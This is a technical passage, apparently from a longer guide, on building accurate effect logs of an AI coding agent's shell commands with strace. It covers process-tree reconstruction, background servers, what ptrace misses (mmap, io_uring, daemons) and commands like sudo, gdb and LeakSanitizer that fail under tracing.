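restart parent with PTRACE_SYSCALL
waitpid(parent)                        # never returns
restart child with PTRACE_SYSCALL      # never reached
```

The second `waitpid` waits for vfork to return in the parent, which cannot happen until the child execs or exits. The child cannot run until the tracer restarts it, so the tracer deadlocks. The same code works with fork, because a forking parent does not wait for its child, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone traces a program that uses vfork. A tracer can avoid this by waiting for any tracee, as strace does, and restarting whichever one has stopped.

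strace had a related problem of its own. According to strace's *NEWS* file, version 6.7, released in January 2024, fixed a deadlock that could occur when `strace -f` exited while it had tracees created by vfork. The 5.16 code suggests why. Before exiting, strace detached from its tracees one at a time. If a tracee was running, strace asked it to stop and then waited for that process alone. A parent suspended in vfork cannot stop until its child execs or exits, and strace may have been holding the child halted. Levin (2023), in *detach-vfork.c*, added a test for detaching from such processes. A harness that interrupts traced builds should use version 6.7 or later.

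Programs start child processes in different ways. Bash uses an ordinary fork. Recent versions of dash, which is `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu, use vfork for simple commands. Since version 4.3, GNU make has used `posix_spawn` by default on systems that provide it. This library function creates a process and starts a program in it, and the GNU C library implements it on Linux by calling clone with `CLONE_VFORK`. Go's standard library passes the same flag to clone directly. Python's `subprocess` module has used vfork on Linux since version 3.10, but it falls back to fork in some cases, such as when the caller supplies a Python function to run in the child before the exec.

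One can see what an installed program does by running it under `strace -f -e trace=%process`, which prints only the calls that create processes, exec programs or end processes. A `clone` or `clone3` call counts as a vfork if its flags include `CLONE_VFORK`.

vfork mainly affects the order of lines in an effect log. It returns in the parent only after the child has exec'd or exited, so the child's first lines always come before the line that gives its ID as the parent's return value. A program that reads the log from top to bottom will therefore encounter processes before it knows their parents.

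### What happens at an exec

A process keeps its process ID, working directory and open file descriptors across an exec, except for descriptors marked close-on-exec. One process ID can therefore refer to several programs in turn. When a shell runs `make > build.log`, a forked copy of the shell opens `build.log` and then execs make. The shell empties the old file, even though the same process goes on to run make.

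A tracer sets `PTRACE_O_TRACEEXEC` to get a `PTRACE_EVENT_EXEC` stop just before a successful exec returns. strace sets this option even without `-f`. If a tracer attached by one of the older methods and leaves the option off, it gets an extra SIGTRAP after each exec instead. That SIGTRAP is hard to distinguish from a real signal, and passing it on would normally kill the program.

Each thread in a process has its own ID, and the ID of the first thread, called the thread group leader, is also the process ID. When any thread execs, the kernel destroys all the others, and the surviving thread takes over the leader's ID. If process 700 has threads 700, 701 and 702, and 702 execs, the new program runs with ID 700.

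The tracer receives a report that thread 701 exited with status 0, although 701 never called exit. Thread 702 disappears without an exit report. Thread 700 appears to return from an exec it never called, possibly after the tracer has already seen it begin to exit. If the tracer keeps each thread's record until it receives that thread's exit report, it will keep 702's record forever. At the exec stop, `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` returns the surviving thread's former ID (since Linux 3.0), so the tracer can transfer 702's record to 700 and delete the rest.

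The Linux manual has an example in which two threads exec at the same time. With numbers filled in, and with the line that strace adds for this situation, it looks like this:

```
701  execve("/bin/foo", ["foo"], ... <unfinished ...>
702  execve("/bin/bar", ["bar"], ... <unfinished ...>
700  +++ superseded by execve in pid 702 +++
700  <... execve resumed>) = 0
```

Only one exec can succeed, and the "superseded" line, not the last line, shows which. It identifies thread 702, whose unfinished call was for `/bin/bar`, so process 700 is now running `bar`, and `foo` never started. Without the "superseded" line, an effect log could attribute everything the process did next to the wrong program. A harness should not use the option `-qqq`, because it suppresses that line.

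This situation is rare in builds because a multithreaded program usually forks before starting another program. The new process contains only a copy of the thread that forked. That copy is the new process's leader, so its ID does not change when it execs.

### A worked example: `make -j2`

Suppose an agent runs this command in a directory with two C source files:

```
make -j2 && rm a.o b.o; echo done
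```

make compiles `a.c` and `b.c` at the same time, links the resulting object files into a program called `app`, and exits. The shell then deletes the object files. The harness starts the command with `strace -f -o trace.log bash -c '...'`. The process tree is:

```
4100 bash
├── 4101 make -j2
│   ├── 4102 cc -c a.c
│   ├── 4103 cc -c b.c
│   └── 4104 cc -o app a.o b.o
└── 4102 rm a.o b.o
```

The process ID 4102 appears twice because Linux reuses IDs. It assigns them in increasing order until it reaches a limit, then starts again near the bottom, skipping any that are in use. In this example, other programs used up the remaining IDs during the build, and `rm` got the first compiler's old ID. This is unlikely in a build this short, but a long test suite can start enough processes to make it happen.

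The trace below is a constructed example. It leaves out start-up and housekeeping calls, and is based on the assumptions that make uses vfork and that the compiler does all its work in one process. GCC would add several more processes.

```
4100  clone(..., flags=...|SIGCHLD, ...) = 4101
4101  execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "-j2"], ...) = 0
4101  vfork( <unfinished ...>
4102  execve("/usr/bin/cc", ["cc", "-c", "a.c"], ... <unfinished ...>
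4101  <... vfork resumed>) = 4102
4102  <... execve resumed>) = 0
4101  vfork( <unfinished ...>
4103  execve("/usr/bin/cc", ["cc", "-c", "b.c"], ...) = 0
4101  <... vfork resumed>) = 4103
4102  openat(AT_FDCWD, "a.o", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666 <unfinished ...>
4103  openat(AT_FDCWD, "b.o", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3
4102  <... openat resumed>) = 3
4103  write(3, "\177ELF"..., 1480) = 1480
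4102  write(3, "\177ELF"..., 1312) = 1312
4102  +++ exited with 0 +++
4103  +++ exited with 0 +++
4101  vfork( <unfinished ...>
4104  execve("/usr/bin/cc", ["cc", "-o", "app", "a.o", "b.o"], ...) = 0
4101  <... vfork resumed>) = 4104
4104  openat(AT_FDCWD, "app", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0777) = 3
4104  +++ exited with 0 +++
4101  +++ exited with 0 +++
4100  clone(..., flags=...|SIGCHLD, ...) = 4102
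4102  execve("/usr/bin/rm", ["rm", "a.o", "b.o"], ...) = 0
4102  unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "a.o", 0) = 0
4102  unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "b.o", 0) = 0
4102  +++ exited with 0 +++
4100  write(1, "done\n", 5) = 5
4100  +++ exited with 0 +++
```

Both compilers write to descriptor 3, but each process has its own descriptor table, so descriptor 3 is `a.o` in process 4102 and `b.o` in process 4103. If the log's lines were grouped by process ID alone, a single process would appear to have created `a.o` and then deleted both object files.

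Four steps turn the trace into a correct list of changes:

1. Join each "unfinished" line to the next "resumed" line with the same ID.
2. Divide the lines for each ID into lifetimes, ending one wherever strace reports that the process exited or that a signal killed it.
3. For each successful fork, vfork or clone, take the ID it returned and find the first lifetime of that ID that begins after the call does. The caller is its parent.
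4. Go through the calls in order. A new process starts with its parent's program, and each successful exec replaces it. Assign every change to the program that the process is running at that point.

The third step has to come before the fourth because of the line order that vfork produces. A clone call with the `CLONE_THREAD` flag creates a thread, so the ID it returns belongs to the calling process and does not start a new branch of the tree.

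The result is:

| Change | Process | Program | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created `a.o` | 4102, first lifetime | `cc -c a.c` | make |
| Created `b.o` | 4103 | `cc -c b.c` | make |
| Created `app` | 4104 | `cc -o app a.o b.o` | make |
| Deleted `a.o` and `b.o` | 4102, second lifetime | `rm a.o b.o` | bash |

The second step is safe because the kernel reports a traced process's exit to the tracer before the parent, and the process's ID stays in use until the parent has collected the exit status. strace can therefore write the "exited" line before a new process gets the same ID. The options `-qq` and `-qqq` suppress these lines, so the log no longer shows where the first process with ID 4102 ended and the second began.

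### Complications in real logs

When two calls overlap, their lines in the trace do not show which took effect first. For example, if two processes rename different files to the same destination in overlapping calls, the trace alone is not enough to determine which file survived. Comparing the trace with the file on disk afterwards may be enough.

A `status` filter avoids split lines because strace then holds back each call until it has finished and prints it on a single line. The setting `-e status=successful,failed,unfinished` keeps calls that succeeded, failed or never returned. In Kranenburg and colleagues' code, strace holds lines back whenever the list omits at least one of the five possible statuses, and this list omits two. The lines then appear in the order in which calls ended, so matching children to parents also requires the `-ttt` option, which adds timestamps showing when each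 call began.

The `-ff` option instead writes a separate file for each process or thread, with the ID at the end of the file name. A companion program, `strace-log-merge`, can combine the files if their lines have timestamps. Reused IDs can destroy data, because strace 5.16 overwrites any existing file with the same name. The trace of `rm` would replace that of the first compiler, and the record of `a.o` being created would be lost. The `-A` option makes strace append instead.

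The `-Y` option makes the log easier for a person to read by printing a command name next to each process ID. The name is less reliable than the path in the exec line because Linux limits the name to 15 characters and a program can change it.

SIGKILL can also end a process in the middle of a system call. The kernel then skips the stop at which strace would have read the result, and strace prints a question mark as the return value. If the call was an `unlink`, the file may or may not be gone, so the effect log should record the outcome as unknown. In rare cases even the call's name is missing. The expected output of strace's *kill_child.c* (2019), a test for one such case, includes lines with `????` in place of the name, and a program that parses traces should accept them.

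Sandboxing tools often put a program in its own PID namespace, where process numbers start again from 1. A clone call inside the sandbox might return 7 while strace labels the same process 4110, because strace uses the numbers of its own namespace. The option `--decode-pids=pidns` prints both numbers, so a reader can link parent and child.

### When a command has ended

An agent working on a web application might run:

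```
python -m http.server 8000 > server.log 2>&1 &
```

The `&` tells the shell to start the server in the background, and the shell then exits. Without tracing, a harness that waits for the shell gets its exit status at once. Under `strace -f`, the harness gets no exit status until the server exits, because strace keeps running as long as it has any tracees. The command appears never to finish, and the harness eventually times out.

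strace does preserve the exit status. It saves the status of the first process it started and uses it as its own when it finally exits. If the shell returned 0 and the server failed an hour later, strace still returns 0, an hour late.

Moving the server away from the shell does not shorten the wait. Server programs often fork and let the parent exit, so the server gets a new parent and no longer appears under the shell in a process listing. The `setsid` command starts a program in a new session. Neither affects ptrace, because the link between tracer and tracee is separate from the link between parent and child.

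#### Running strace in the background with `-D`

Normally the harness starts strace, which starts the command as its child. With strace's `-D` option, the process that the harness started becomes the command, and strace runs as the command's grandchild. The option was meant to preserve the link between parent and child, according to *new -D option*, the patch that introduced it.

To do this, the 5.16 code has the original process fork a child, which forks a grandchild. The grandchild attaches to the original process and then kills the child. The original process, which has been waiting for the child to die, then execs the command. The command therefore has no unexpected children, and its parent is the harness, as it would be without strace.

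The harness therefore detects the end of the command when the shell exits, while strace keeps recording the server in the background. In this mode, strace closes its copies of standard input and output but keeps standard error open so that it can print error messages. If a harness reads standard error through a pipe until every process has closed its end, it will wait for strace, and therefore for the server, even though the server itself writes to a file. The harness should wait for the command's process to exit instead.

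When a command times out, a harness often ends it by sending a signal to its process group, a set of related processes that can receive signals together. With `-D`, strace is in the same group and would also receive the signal. `-DD` puts strace in a separate group, so it can keep running and record how the other processes ended. `-DDD` also gives it a separate session.

#### Ending the remaining processes with `--kill-on-exit`

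Traced processes can keep running after strace is killed, because the kernel detaches all of a tracer's tracees when the tracer dies. A harness that sends SIGKILL to strace after a timeout may therefore leave the whole build running, with nothing recording it.

A gentler signal, such as SIGTERM, may have no effect, because strace ignores it by default when it starts a command and writes its output to a file with `-o`, according to *strace(1)*. When strace accepts the signal, as it does when printing to the terminal, the 5.16 code passes it on only to the first process and detaches from the others, so the shell would end but the server would keep running.

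Levin (2023) announced an option for this, `--kill-on-exit`, in *strace 6.6 released*. It sets `PTRACE_O_EXITKILL` on every tracee, so the kernel sends them all SIGKILL when the tracer exits. The option does not make strace exit any earlier, so strace still waits for a background server, and the kernel kills the server only if something ends strace first.

The two options can be combined, and the outcomes for the server example are:

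| Options | The harness sees the command end | If the harness kills strace while the server is running |
|---|---|---|
| `-f` | When the server exits | The server continues without a log |
| `-f --kill-on-exit` | When the server exits | The kernel kills the server |
| `-f -D` | When the shell exits | The server continues without a log |
| `-f -D --kill-on-exit` | When the shell exits | The kernel kills the server |

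The last combination suits an agent that starts servers on purpose. The model gets its result promptly, the log keeps growing while the server runs, and the harness can end everything the command started by killing strace at the end of the session. `--kill-on-exit` does not work with `-p`, which attaches strace to a running process. `--seccomp-bpf`, which reduces the number of stops, turns on `--kill-on-exit` automatically, so adding it for speed can change whether a server survives.

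#### Two end times for one command

An effect log should store two end times for each command. The first is when the shell exits and the harness can give the model a result. The second is when the last traced process exits, after which the command's own processes can make no further changes. The log should also mark changes made between the two times. Otherwise, if a server the command started writes to a database file while the agent is running its next command, a reviewer comparing the disk before and after that next command would attribute the write to the wrong command.

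The harness can use the process tree to assign each change to the right command, even when one long-lived shell runs all the commands, as in Anthropic's Bash tool. The marker line that the tool's sample code prints after each command appears in the trace as a `write` by the shell. If the shell forked a process between the third and fourth markers, that process and all its descendants belong to the fourth command, however late they make their changes. By default, strace truncates strings to 32 bytes, so the harness has to raise the limit with `-s` if the marker is longer.

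## Static binaries, and changes that strace does not show

A traced command may start programs written in C, Go or Rust, only some of which load shared libraries. strace records them all the same way because the kernel stops a traced thread at each system call, whichever code made it. LD_PRELOAD interception, another common method, works only on programs that call functions in shared libraries, so it misses static binaries entirely. But even a trace that covers every process leaves out some changes. For example, a program can change a file by writing to a copy mapped into its memory, or send a request to a service that is already running and makes the change outside the trace.

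### Recording library calls instead of system calls

A C program usually makes system calls through functions in the C library, such as `open`. The C library is usually a shared library, a separate file that the dynamic loader brings into the process at start-up. ADMIN's *Hidden Treasures* (2022), a magazine article about a tracing library, explains that if several libraries provide a function with the same name, the program gets the first one. The environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` names a library to load before the others. If that library has its own `open`, the program calls this substitute, which can write a log entry and then call the real function.

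The substitute runs inside the program's process, so this method adds much less overhead than ptrace. However, it can record only calls that go through a shared library. A static binary carries its own copy of the library code, so no loader runs to bring in the substitute. Go programs typically make system calls directly, so they bypass the C library even when a loader is present.

strace records system calls in the same way whatever language a program is written in and however it is linked. If a Go program deletes `cache.db`, the trace contains a line such as `unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "cache.db", 0) = 0`, just as it would for `rm`. Static binaries produce shorter traces because they don't load shared libraries, which adds many lines at start-up.

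*Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes Rattle, a build system that runs a plain list of commands and records which files each one reads and writes. On the next build, Rattle skips a command if none of those files has changed. On Linux, it records file accesses with a preloaded library, so it cannot trace static binaries or programs that make system calls directly. If such a program reads a configuration file, Rattle does not record that dependency and may skip the command after someone edits the file. The developers planned to fix this by adding BigBro, a tracer that uses ptrace.

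Spall and colleagues report that the limits of their tracing caused no serious problems in practice. They mostly tested C projects built with Make, such as Redis, Vim and tmux, where the compiler and most other tools use the shared C library. A coding agent runs a wider range of programs. For example, the command-line clients for Docker and GitHub are both written in Go, and a log made with a preloaded library would probably omit the files they change. Someone reading the log could not tell whether these programs had changed any files.

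Rattle's tracing also provides only a list of files after the command has finished, without the order or time of each access. The developers listed order and time as desired improvements, and strace provides both.

### How Gentoo's sandbox chooses a method

Users of Gentoo Linux compile most of their software from source, often as root, the user with unrestricted permissions, so a faulty build script could overwrite system files. Gentoo's sandbox guards against this by checking file operations against a set of permitted locations. It logs any operation that is not allowed and returns an error to the program.

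According to Gentoo's description, sandbox normally uses a preloaded library but switches to ptrace for static binaries and for setuid and setgid programs. A setuid program, such as `sudo`, runs with the permissions of the file's owner instead of those of the user who started it, and a setgid program runs with the permissions of the file's group. The C library discards `LD_PRELOAD` for setuid and setgid programs because otherwise any user could load their own code into a program running as root.

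When a program calls exec, the preloaded library checks the file about to run for a header called `PT_INTERP`, which names the dynamic loader the file needs. If the header is missing, the file is a static binary and sandbox uses ptrace. One of the patches collected under Frysinger (2012), *proj/sandbox:master commit in*, makes sandbox also use ptrace for any setuid or setgid program started by an ordinary user, even if the program has the header. The patch gives `mount` and `umount` as examples of programs whose changes sandbox would otherwise miss. Later versions also use ptrace for programs that export certain internal C library functions.

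These rules fail for some Go programs. A Go program that includes C code often needs a dynamic loader but still makes most of its system calls directly. It has a `PT_INTERP` header, so sandbox would run it with the preloaded library and miss those calls. A tool that uses ptrace for everything avoids this problem, but it has to pause every program.

Sandbox cannot always use ptrace when its rules require it. Yama, a Linux kernel security module, restricts ptrace through a setting called `ptrace_scope`. According to Gentoo's source code, if the setting is 2 and an ordinary user runs a static binary, sandbox prints "Unable to trace static ELF" (ELF is the format of Linux executables) and lets the program run unmonitored. If the setting is 1, sandbox traces the program but not its children.

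Tracing the children can fail because sandbox starts a new tracer for each one. Sandbox detaches from the child with a stop signal, which keeps the child halted until the new tracer attaches. When `ptrace_scope` is 1, Yama lets an ordinary user's process attach only to its own descendants, so the new tracer cannot attach to the child. This setting does not affect strace when strace starts the command itself, because the kernel attaches all the command's descendants to the same tracer.

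ptrace is also unavailable under QEMU's user-mode emulation, which runs programs compiled for a different type of processor. In a Gentoo bug report, sandbox 2.13 stopped a build for this reason, whereas version 2.10 had only printed a warning. strace would fail in such an environment too, so a harness should test it there before relying on it.

### 32-bit programs on a 64-bit system

Most 64-bit Linux systems can also run 32-bit programs, such as one that an agent compiles with `gcc -m32` to test portability. These programs use a different application binary interface (ABI), the low-level rules that include the numbering of system calls. On x86 processors, the same number can refer to unrelated calls:

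| Number | In a 64-bit program | In a 32-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | `fstat` (get information about an open file) | `open` |
| 10 | `mprotect` (change permissions on memory) | `unlink` (delete a file) |
| 38 | `setitimer` (set a timer) | `rename` |

A tracer that used 64-bit system call numbers for a 32-bit program would report a file deletion as a change to memory permissions. strace avoids this by checking which ABI the program is using. According to *strace(1)*, a 64-bit x86 version can decode ordinary 32-bit programs and programs that use x32, a rarer ABI with 32-bit addresses on a 64-bit processor. On 64-bit ARM, strace can also decode 32-bit ARM programs.

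This support is a compile-time option, and `strace -V` shows whether a copy of strace has it. `m32-mpers` in the output means that strace can decode 32-bit programs properly. `no-m32-mpers` means that it can trace them but lacks the layouts of 32-bit data structures, so paths and call names should still be correct, but details such as file sizes may be wrong.

strace prints the names that belong to the program's own ABI. A 32-bit program may therefore produce lines for `chown32` or `truncate64`, which a log that looks only for `chown` and `truncate` would miss. strace can print a message when a process changes ABI, but it suppresses these messages by default when it starts a command and writes the trace to a file.

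LD_PRELOAD interception needs a second copy of its library for 32-bit programs, because a 32-bit process cannot load a 64-bit library.

### Writes through memory-mapped files

Gentoo's ptrace code checks calls that open, rename or delete files, but not `write`. It can refuse access when a program opens a file, so it does not need to check each write. Recording writes is normally useful in an effect log, because a program can open a file for writing and leave it unchanged. But a program that changes a file through a memory mapping may not call `write`.

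The `mmap` system call can make a file appear as part of a process's memory. The program can then change the file as it would a variable, and the kernel copies the new contents to disk later. The program makes these changes with ordinary processor instructions rather than system calls, so they do not cause ptrace-stops.

Some linkers, including LLVM's lld, write their output this way. (A linker combines compiled files into a finished program.) This constructed trace shows a linker creating a program called `app`:

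```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "app.tmp4f1c09a", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0777) = 5
ftruncate(5, 16384) = 0
mmap(NULL, 16384, PROT_READ|PROT_WRITE, MAP_SHARED, 5, 0) = 0x7f3c5a200000
close(5) = 0
munmap(0x7f3c5a200000, 16384) = 0
rename("app.tmp4f1c09a", "app") = 0
```

`ftruncate` sets the size of the new file, and `mmap` maps it into memory. The linker then writes the whole program into the mapping before `munmap` removes it, but none of those writes appear in the trace. The log shows a file opened for writing, its size and its final name, but not its contents. The mapping remains usable after the process closes the file descriptor, so the file can still change after the `close` line.

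The flags on the `mmap` line show whether the process could change the file. `PROT_WRITE` lets it write to the mapped memory, and `MAP_SHARED` makes those changes reach the file. With `MAP_PRIVATE`, they stay in the process. The dynamic loader creates writable private mappings of shared libraries whenever it starts a program, so a logger that checked only for `PROT_WRITE` would report a change to the C library for almost every command.

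If a program maps an existing file into memory and edits it there, the trace shows only that the contents may have changed. The harness can check by comparing the file with an earlier copy. Tracing only strace's `%file` group would miss the mapping, because that group covers calls that take a file name and `mmap` takes a file descriptor. The `%memory` group includes `mmap`.

### Operations queued through io_uring

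io_uring is a Linux interface that lets a program submit several file or network operations together. According to *io_uring(7)*, the program and the kernel share ring buffers, areas of memory that serve as queues. The program places requests in one queue, and the kernel places results in another. Each request describes the equivalent system call and its parameters, as a manual page published by openSUSE explains. A program can therefore delete a file by queuing the equivalent of `unlinkat` without making that call.

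The program normally submits its requests with `io_uring_enter`. The arguments listed in Arch Linux's *io_uring_enter(2)* include the number of requests to submit, but not what they are. If a program deletes three temporary files this way, the trace might contain only this constructed line:

```
io_uring_enter(4, 3, 3, IORING_ENTER_GETEVENTS, NULL, 8) = 3
```

The program submitted three requests and waited for three results. The line would look the same if the program had read from three files, and it does not show whether any operation succeeded. In an optional mode, a kernel thread collects requests as the program adds them, so strace may print no line for a submission. The logger should therefore mark a command's record as incomplete whenever it contains `io_uring_setup`, the call that creates the queues.

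The gap is smaller if the program opens a file with an ordinary `openat` and uses io_uring only to write to it. The log then shows which file was open for writing, as it does for a memory-mapped file.

strace's developers continue to add support for io_uring, but two recent release announcements do not mention decoding the requests submitted with `io_uring_enter`. Levin (2026), in *strace 6.19 released*, lists decoding of that call's extended arguments. It also describes decoding queue entries, but only for `io_uring_register`, a different call. Levin (2026), in *strace 7.2 released*, announced in August, adds only a few smaller io_uring items.

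For Node.js, the gap is small by default. Its io_uring support covered only file operations, and the February 2024 security releases turned it off by default, according to a maintainer's comment in a Node.js issue. An ordinary `npm install` should therefore produce normal file calls. A user can turn io_uring back on with the `UV_USE_IO_URING` environment variable (Node.js, *UV_USE_IO_URING=value*), and a harness can remove that variable before it starts a command.

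That default does not cover compiled programs that come with Node.js packages. For example, mediasoup, a package for audio and video calls, includes a worker program that uses io_uring by default if the system supports it. Its developers added an option to disable io_uring after the worker failed on systems where the kernel did not allow it to set up the queues. If an administrator blocks io_uring to get a fuller trace, most programs should fall back to ordinary system calls, but some may fail as mediasoup did.

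### Clock queries through the vDSO

Some requests that look like system calls never enter the kernel. Because programs read the time so often, Linux provides a faster way to do it. The kernel places a small library, the vDSO (virtual dynamic shared object), in the memory of every process, along with the data needed to compute the time. The C library calls the vDSO instead of the kernel, and according to *vdso(7)*, these calls do not appear in strace's output.

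The manual lists four vDSO functions for 64-bit x86 systems. Three return the time, and the fourth returns the processor the program is running on. None changes anything on disk, so an effect log misses no disk changes when strace does not show these calls. If an agent runs `date > build-info.txt`, the trace shows the shell opening the file and `date` writing the text, but it usually has no line for reading the clock.

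The omission can matter when explaining why two builds differ. If a compiler includes the current time in its output, the traces of both builds may show the same input files and no source for the difference.

### File contents that strace cuts short

The default limit of 32 bytes can hide the important part of a change. Suppose a setup script adds the address of a database to a configuration file called `.env`:

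```
openat(AT_FDCWD, ".env", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_APPEND, 0666) = 3
write(3, "DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhos"..., 45) = 45
```

The printed text stops before the database name, so the reader cannot tell whether the script chose `test` or `production`. The command text may not help either if the agent ran only `./setup.sh`. Raising the limit or saving a copy of `.env` after the command would record the whole line.

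Raising strace's limit on how much data it prints does not help when the data never passes through the program's memory. Recent versions of GNU `cp` can use `copy_file_range` to have the kernel copy data directly from one file to another. On file systems that support it, `cp` can instead make the new file share the old one's storage with an `ioctl` call that takes the argument `FICLONE`. In both cases, the trace identifies the source and the destination but contains none of the data. A logger that tracks file contents only through `write` calls would record the new file as empty, so it should treat a successful `copy_file_range` or `FICLONE` call as a change to the destination.

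### Work done by a running service

An agent can delete a file in its project directory with this command:

```
docker run --rm -v "$PWD:/work" alpine rm /work/app.conf
```

Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments. The option `-v` makes the current directory available inside the container as `/work`. The `docker` command does not start the container itself. It sends a request to a background service, which is normally already running. A constructed trace might contain these lines:

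```
connect(3, {sa_family=AF_UNIX, sun_path="/var/run/docker.sock"}, 23) = 0
write(3, "POST /v1.47/containers/create HT"..., 1630) = 1630
```

The first line shows a connection to Docker's service, and the second shows the start of a request to create a container. strace cuts off the request before the instruction to run `rm`. Even the full text would record only what the client requested. The deletion happens in a process outside the traced tree, so the log has no `unlinkat` line for `app.conf`.

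The `-f` option does not help, because no traced process started the service. According to the strace manual, a traced process can also create a child that strace does not trace.

strace can attach to a running service with `-p`, but this may require root permissions, and the trace would include work for other users of the service. Attaching to Docker's main service would still miss the deletion, because that service passes the job to another one, containerd. Docker's own logs or a comparison of the project directory before and after the command would be more useful.

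How much of a database change appears in the log depends on the database's design. SQLite is a library that runs inside the program using it, so when an agent deletes a row with the `sqlite3` command, the trace normally includes writes to the database file. PostgreSQL uses a separate server to change the files. When an agent deletes a row with the PostgreSQL client, `psql`, the trace shows the connection and part of the query, but not the file changes. Encryption would hide the query too. A trace of `git push` to a remote server also shows the connection but not the changes on the server.

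Some build tools, such as Gradle, normally leave a background process running so that the next build starts faster. If an agent runs `./gradlew build` twice under separate `strace -f` processes, the first strace is still tracing the background process during the second build. Files created by the second build may appear in the first command's log, while the second log mostly shows a connection to the background process. Because the process tree alone gives the wrong attribution here, the harness should either run Gradle with `--no-daemon`, so that the process ends with the build, or use timestamps to match the changes to the second command.

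## Commands that behave differently under strace

Tracing can make a command fail that would otherwise succeed. This matters more for an agent than for a person debugging a program, because the model chooses its next command based on the error message. If the message suggests a file system problem, the model may try to repair the file system even though strace caused the failure.

### sudo and other set-user-ID programs

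`sudo` gets root's permissions from the set-user-ID (setuid) bit on its program file. According to Arch Linux's copy of the `execve` manual page, the kernel ignores this bit when the process calling exec has a tracer. The kernel then also ignores file capabilities, which give a program selected root powers. Otherwise, any user could start `sudo` under a tracer, rewrite its memory and run whatever they liked as root.

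The exec succeeds, but sudo runs with the ordinary user's permissions. It prints "effective uid is not 0", suggests that its file system may have the `nosuid` option set, and exits. Red Hat's *How to run strace on setuid binaries like sudo?* lists this error for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 to 10. An agent that ran `sudo apt-get install jq` might respond by inspecting mount options or reinstalling sudo, neither of which would help.

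People make this mistake too. In a 2014 Ubuntu bug report, *Sudo hangs after resume*, a user submitted a trace of sudo to help explain the hang. Someone replied that sudo had exited early because it was being traced, and that anyone could get an identical log by running `strace sudo ls`.

Other programs can fail less clearly. Podman, for instance, can run containers without root, but it relies on a privileged helper, `newuidmap`, to set up their user IDs. A harness can look for such cases by checking whether the program file named in each successful exec line has a set-user-ID bit, a set-group-ID bit or file capabilities.

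The remedy is to run strace as root and have it start the command as the ordinary user, here called `dev`:

```
strace -f -u dev -o trace.log bash -c 'sudo apt-get install -y jq'
```

According to *strace(1)*, the `-u` option makes set-user-ID programs work correctly, because the kernel honors the set-user-ID bit when the tracer has sufficient privileges. However, the part of the harness that starts strace has to run as root. `-u` also doesn't change environment variables, so the harness may need to set `HOME` with the `-E` option to keep programs from looking for their settings in root's home directory.

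Another approach in the manual is to set the set-user-ID bit on strace itself. That would let anyone who runs strace trace any user's processes, so the manual recommends it only for users who already have full root privileges. It is a poor choice on a machine where the agent can also run strace.

If the agent's commands already run as root, as they often do in containers, sudo starts with user ID 0 and passes its check for root privileges without the setuid bit.

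#### A conflict with `--seccomp-bpf`

`--seccomp-bpf` makes tracing faster, but it can break sudo again. Kolomoiets (2020), in *Sudo effective user don't work with --seccomp-bpf*, successfully ran `sudo true` under a root strace with `-u`. With `--seccomp-bpf` and `-f` added, sudo printed the same error as under an unprivileged tracer.

The cause is a setting called `no_new_privs`. Once a process has this setting, an exec cannot give it additional privileges, according to the kernel documentation in *no new privs*. Its descendants inherit the setting and cannot turn it off. A process without administrative privileges must turn it on before installing a seccomp filter, according to the Linux manual's *seccomp(2)*.

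strace installs its filter as late as possible before the exec. As Levin explained in reply to Kolomoiets, strace has by then already switched to the ordinary user and given up its privileges, so it needs `no_new_privs`. Installing the filter earlier would apply it to strace's own code for switching users, and Levin saw no simple solution. The current manual does not mention the conflict, so a harness should test the two options together on its own version of strace. If sudo fails, the harness has to choose between faster tracing and working set-user-ID programs.

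### Debuggers and a second strace

A thread can have only one tracer at a time. When another process tries to attach, the kernel returns EPERM ("Operation not permitted").

Suppose an agent runs `gdb ./app` under `strace -f` to find out why a program crashes. gdb creates a child process to run the program, and the kernel automatically attaches strace to that child. The child then asks for gdb to become its tracer, and the request fails. This constructed line shows how the failure appears in the trace:

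```
5203  ptrace(PTRACE_TRACEME) = -1 EPERM (Operation not permitted)
```

The agent sees gdb fail to start the program and may conclude that the machine forbids debugging. The same thing happens if the agent runs its own strace or the record-and-replay debugger rr.

Without `-f`, the debugger works, but the log omits the program it runs. The `-b execve` option is no better, because it makes strace detach from a process when it calls `execve`, and most of the changes a shell command makes happen after that call. The practical remedy is to run debugger commands without tracing and compare the disk before and after, though this gives a less detailed record.

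A tracer can avoid this conflict by emulating ptrace. When one program recorded by rr tries to trace another, rr carries out the request itself. O'Callahan (2018) reports in *ASAN And LSAN Work In rr* that LeakSanitizer, which depends on ptrace, works under rr but fails under gdb. strace does not emulate ptrace in this way.

### Test suites built with LeakSanitizer

An agent may run into the one-tracer rule without starting a debugger, for example by running a program built with LeakSanitizer, which finds memory that a C or C++ program allocated and can no longer reach. *All about LeakSanitizer* explains that the compiler option `-fsanitize=address` enables it by default on systems that support it. Many projects use that option for their tests, mainly to find invalid memory accesses, so developers often use LeakSanitizer without asking for it by name.

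LeakSanitizer normally checks for leaks when the program exits. To search the program's memory safely, it first has to halt every thread. The source code in LLVM's *sanitizer_stoptheworld_linux_libcdep.cpp* shows how it does this:

1. It creates a helper process that shares the program's memory.
2. The helper tries to attach to each of the program's threads with `PTRACE_ATTACH`, which would halt them.
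3. Under strace, each thread already has a tracer, so every attempt fails.
4. The helper gives up without searching for leaks.

The program then prints "LeakSanitizer has encountered a fatal error" and a hint that "LeakSanitizer does not work under ptrace (strace, gdb, etc)", as the code in *lsan_common.cpp* shows. This is the expected behaviour in the compiler project LLVM, whose *strace test* compiles a program that allocates 42 bytes, runs it under strace, and checks that it fails with these messages.

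By this point the program has finished its own work, so an agent could see every assertion in a test pass and the test still fail. The exit status is the same as for a real leak (by default, 1 with AddressSanitizer and 23 when LeakSanitizer runs alone). The hint is the only clear sign that tracing caused the failure, and a test runner that hides the output of individual tests may hide it too.

Before a change by LLVM (2016), LeakSanitizer under ptrace printed many false leak reports instead of stopping. This was worse, because an agent given those reports could have spent a long time "fixing" correct code.

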